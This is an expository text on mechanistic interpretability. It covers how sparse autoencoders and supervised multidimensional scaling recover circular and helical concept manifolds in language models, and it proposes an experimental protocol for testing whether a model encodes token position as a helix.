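Suppose positions lie on a circle and a sparse dictionary contains six features, pointing at 0°, 60°, 120° and so on. The point at 20° is 0.74 times the first feature plus 0.39 times the second. At 50° the amounts are 0.20 and 0.88. Each feature is active up to 60° on either side of its own direction, so it covers a third of the circle and shares half of that range with each neighbour. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern of overlapping ranges for character count.

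The same six features can rebuild every other point in the plane, including the points inside the circle. The ranges therefore show the order of the positions but not the path they follow. Seeing the path requires plotting the joint activity of the whole group.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how well this works on data with known shapes. They made 48 shapes of eight types, among them circles, helices, tori and Möbius strips, and placed each in its own small subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They then trained sparse autoencoders with 512 features on the data, allowing between 3 and 25 features to be active at once. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from the interpretability company behind the study, describes three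 outcomes:

- In shattering, each feature represents its own small region of a shape.
- In compact capture, a few features serve as coordinates for the whole shape.
- In dilution, many features with partly overlapping regions share the work.

Compact capture worked best when about four features could be active at once. With many more, the shapes became diluted. Bhalla and colleagues still recovered them by grouping features according to which tend to be active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each feature is active overall. Rebuilding the data from one group at a time reproduced all eight types of shape, including the helices and tori.

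These conditions were favourable because the data contained almost no noise, all the shapes were equally large, and each appeared independently of the others. Token position, however, is present at every token and often varies together with other counters, such as the number of sentences so far, so a method based on joint activity could easily merge position with those counters.

In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, Bhalla and colleagues found dilution for concepts such as temperature, colour and year. The autoencoders needed many more features than each shape has dimensions. Some excess is unavoidable, because a standard sparse autoencoder can add features but not subtract them. Two features can reach only a wedge of the plane, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. For the concept of year, most autoencoders learned some features that were active for one year in every ten and others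 that marked the decade. A feature that is active over several separate ranges can therefore be part of an orderly code.

A feature's direction is a poor guide to which group it belongs to. In a test with nine features for three concepts, the cosine similarity between features did not separate the concepts, but their joint activity did. Individual features also differed a lot between autoencoders. But the autoencoders agreed closely when Bhalla and colleagues compared them only on points from one concept's curve, so the curve is more reproducible than the list of features.

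### Comparing candidate shapes

Researchers can also name several shapes in advance and measure which fits best. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, describe each shape by the distances it implies between labelled points. On a straight line, the distance between two dates is proportional to the time between them. On a circle, it is the length of the chord, so December is close to January. Their method finds the linear projection of the hidden states, usually to three dimensions, whose distances best match the chosen ones. It then measures the error on examples that it did not use for fitting:

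stress = Σ (projected distance − ideal distance)² / Σ (ideal distance)²

One study applied this method to dates, durations and times of day in several open models. Given sentences about three people's birthdays, the hidden states at the end of the prompt formed a circle when the model had to find a person by order of date, but clusters when it had to find the person born in a certain season. A shape found with one kind of prompt may therefore not appear with another, which is also a reason for caution about position curves measured on a single kind of text.

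Tiblias and colleagues tested the method with randomised labels as a control. In one test on Llama-3.2-3B, the negative logarithm of the stress, where higher is better, fell from 2.17 to 0.47. The method therefore does not find a given shape in arbitrary data. It is worse at choosing between shapes, because their scores are often close. Tiblias and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on many resampled data sets until one shape scored reliably better than the others, though a reliable difference can still be small.

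We should expect close scores if the vectors lie on a curve in several dimensions. A helix looks like a circle from one direction and a straight line from another, and the method allows either direction, so both hypotheses can fit well, and both are partly right.

The method also tests only the shapes on its list, which here had lines, semicircles, circles and clusters, but no helix or torus. Adding them would be easy. For two positions δ apart on a helix with radius r, period P and an advance of h per position, the squared distance is

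4r² sin²(πδ/P) + h²δ²

For a curve on a torus, a second sine term with its own radius and period replaces h²δ². A helix becomes a circle when h is 0 and a straight line when r is 0, so it can always fit the data used to choose its parameters at least as well as either of those shapes. A fair comparison has to account for the helix's extra flexibility.

Kumar and colleagues calculate the evidence for each shape, which is the probability of the data given that shape, averaged over all the ways of orienting and scaling it. A flexible shape can fit many different data sets, so its average is low unless the flexibility is needed to fit the data. They accept a shape only if its evidence is at least about 150 times that of a baseline, a cubic curve with no repeating part.

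This threshold is less strict than it looks. Evidence accumulates over thousands of arithmetic problems, so even a slight improvement in fit can produce an enormous ratio. The cubic is also a weak baseline because it has at most two turning points in any direction, while the fourth and later components of a smooth random path have three or more. A shape made of waves could therefore fit better than the cubic even if the path never repeats. Adding random walks with momentum to the comparison would address this problem.

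They also contributed a test of whether a shape belongs to the quantity in question. Before the experiments, they listed related quantities for each quantity they studied. For the last digit of 23 × 17, the list includes the product of the last digits, 3 × 7. They then removed the directions that encode the related quantities and fitted the shapes again. They say the quantity "owns" the shape if the shape's advantage over the baseline grows, and has "inherited" it if the advantage shrinks or stays the same.

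In GPT-J, for example, the sum of the two tens digits had a shape of its own at layer 20. Removing the codes for the separate digits nearly doubled the logarithm of the evidence ratio. The last digit of a product never had a shape of its own in any of the three models.

The rule favours "inherited" because it counts a shape as inherited if its advantage shrinks at all, even when the shape survives the removal almost intact. The removal can also delete directions that belong to the quantity itself, and an inherited shape can look owned if the list is missing an entry. Ownership does not show that the model uses a shape, since removing the shape's directions clearly affected the answer about as often in owned cases (41%) as in inherited ones (42%). Only 46 of 1,330 cases met all the criteria: the quantity was readable, had a well-supported shape, owned that shape, and affected the output.

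Studies of position need the same test, because many measures of position change together. A curve that appears to represent the number of characters since the last line break could instead represent the number of tokens since the break or, in text where every line has the same width, such as T-Tech's, the space left on the line.

### A protocol for a claim about position

Suppose someone claims that a model with a learned position table encodes token position as a helix in its middle layers, that the helix turns once every 200 tokens, and that attention heads use the turns. The following experiments would test each part of the claim.

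The texts should vary position independently of content, for example by placing each of 1,000 passages at many positions between 1 and 800, with different amounts of unrelated text in front. The unrelated text should contain sentences and lines of very different lengths, so that token position does not determine the number of sentences or line breaks so far. The analysis should exclude the first few tokens, because their hidden states are often extreme.

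The next step is to average the hidden states at each position over half of the passages and apply PCA. If the claim is correct, two components should have a period of 200 tokens and be a quarter of a cycle apart. They should keep that period when the analysis covers only positions 1 to 400.

A researcher can generate 1,000 smooth random paths in which neighbouring vectors are as similar as they are in the real path, and repeat the analysis with shifted position labels. If they found the period of 200 by searching, they need to run the same search on the random paths, because a long enough search finds some period in almost any path. The claim passes this test if very few random paths contain a pair of waves as strong as the real one.

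A stricter test is whether a helix fitted to the average vectors at positions 1 to 400 in one half of the passages predicts those at positions 401 to 800 in the other half. For the prediction to hold, the curve must continue for two more turns at the same rate, which a smooth random path would do only by chance.

A first test of whether the model uses the code is to remove the whole subspace that contains the helix. The usual control removes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions, but Kumar and colleagues point out that such a subspace contains very little of a hidden state's variance. A fairer control removes the same number of dimensions and about as much variance as the helix subspace contains, for instance from directions that encode content.

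Moving the hidden state along the curve is more informative. Bhalla and colleagues did this in Llama 3.1 8B for temperatures, ages and days of the week, by stepping from the average hidden state for one value to the average for the next. The probabilities of related words, such as "cold" and "warm", changed smoothly. But a model that used only one steadily changing direction could respond the same way, so the steady part of the helix and its turns need separate tests.

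Suppose a head attends ten tokens back, so that at position 360 it normally attends to position 350. We can change the position code of the token at 300 and see how much attention it receives:

| New position code for the token at 300 | If the head uses only the steady part | If the head uses only the turns |
|---|---|---|
| Steady part and angle of position 350 | More attention | More attention |
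| Steady part of 350, angle of 300 | More attention | No change |
| Steady part of 300, angle of 350 | No change | More attention |
| Average of the codes for 250 and 350 | No change | No clear match at any offset |

The last row works because positions 250 and 350 are half a turn apart on the circle, so the midpoint of the straight line between them is the circle's centre, where the angle is undefined. The midpoint's steady part still matches that of position 300.

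If both partial changes have some effect, the head combines the steady part with the turns. If none of the changes has an effect, the head may be using another copy of position, like the second code in GPT-2 small, so the experiment should be repeated, changing both copies together. It should also measure the model's next-token predictions, because a head's attention can change without affecting them.
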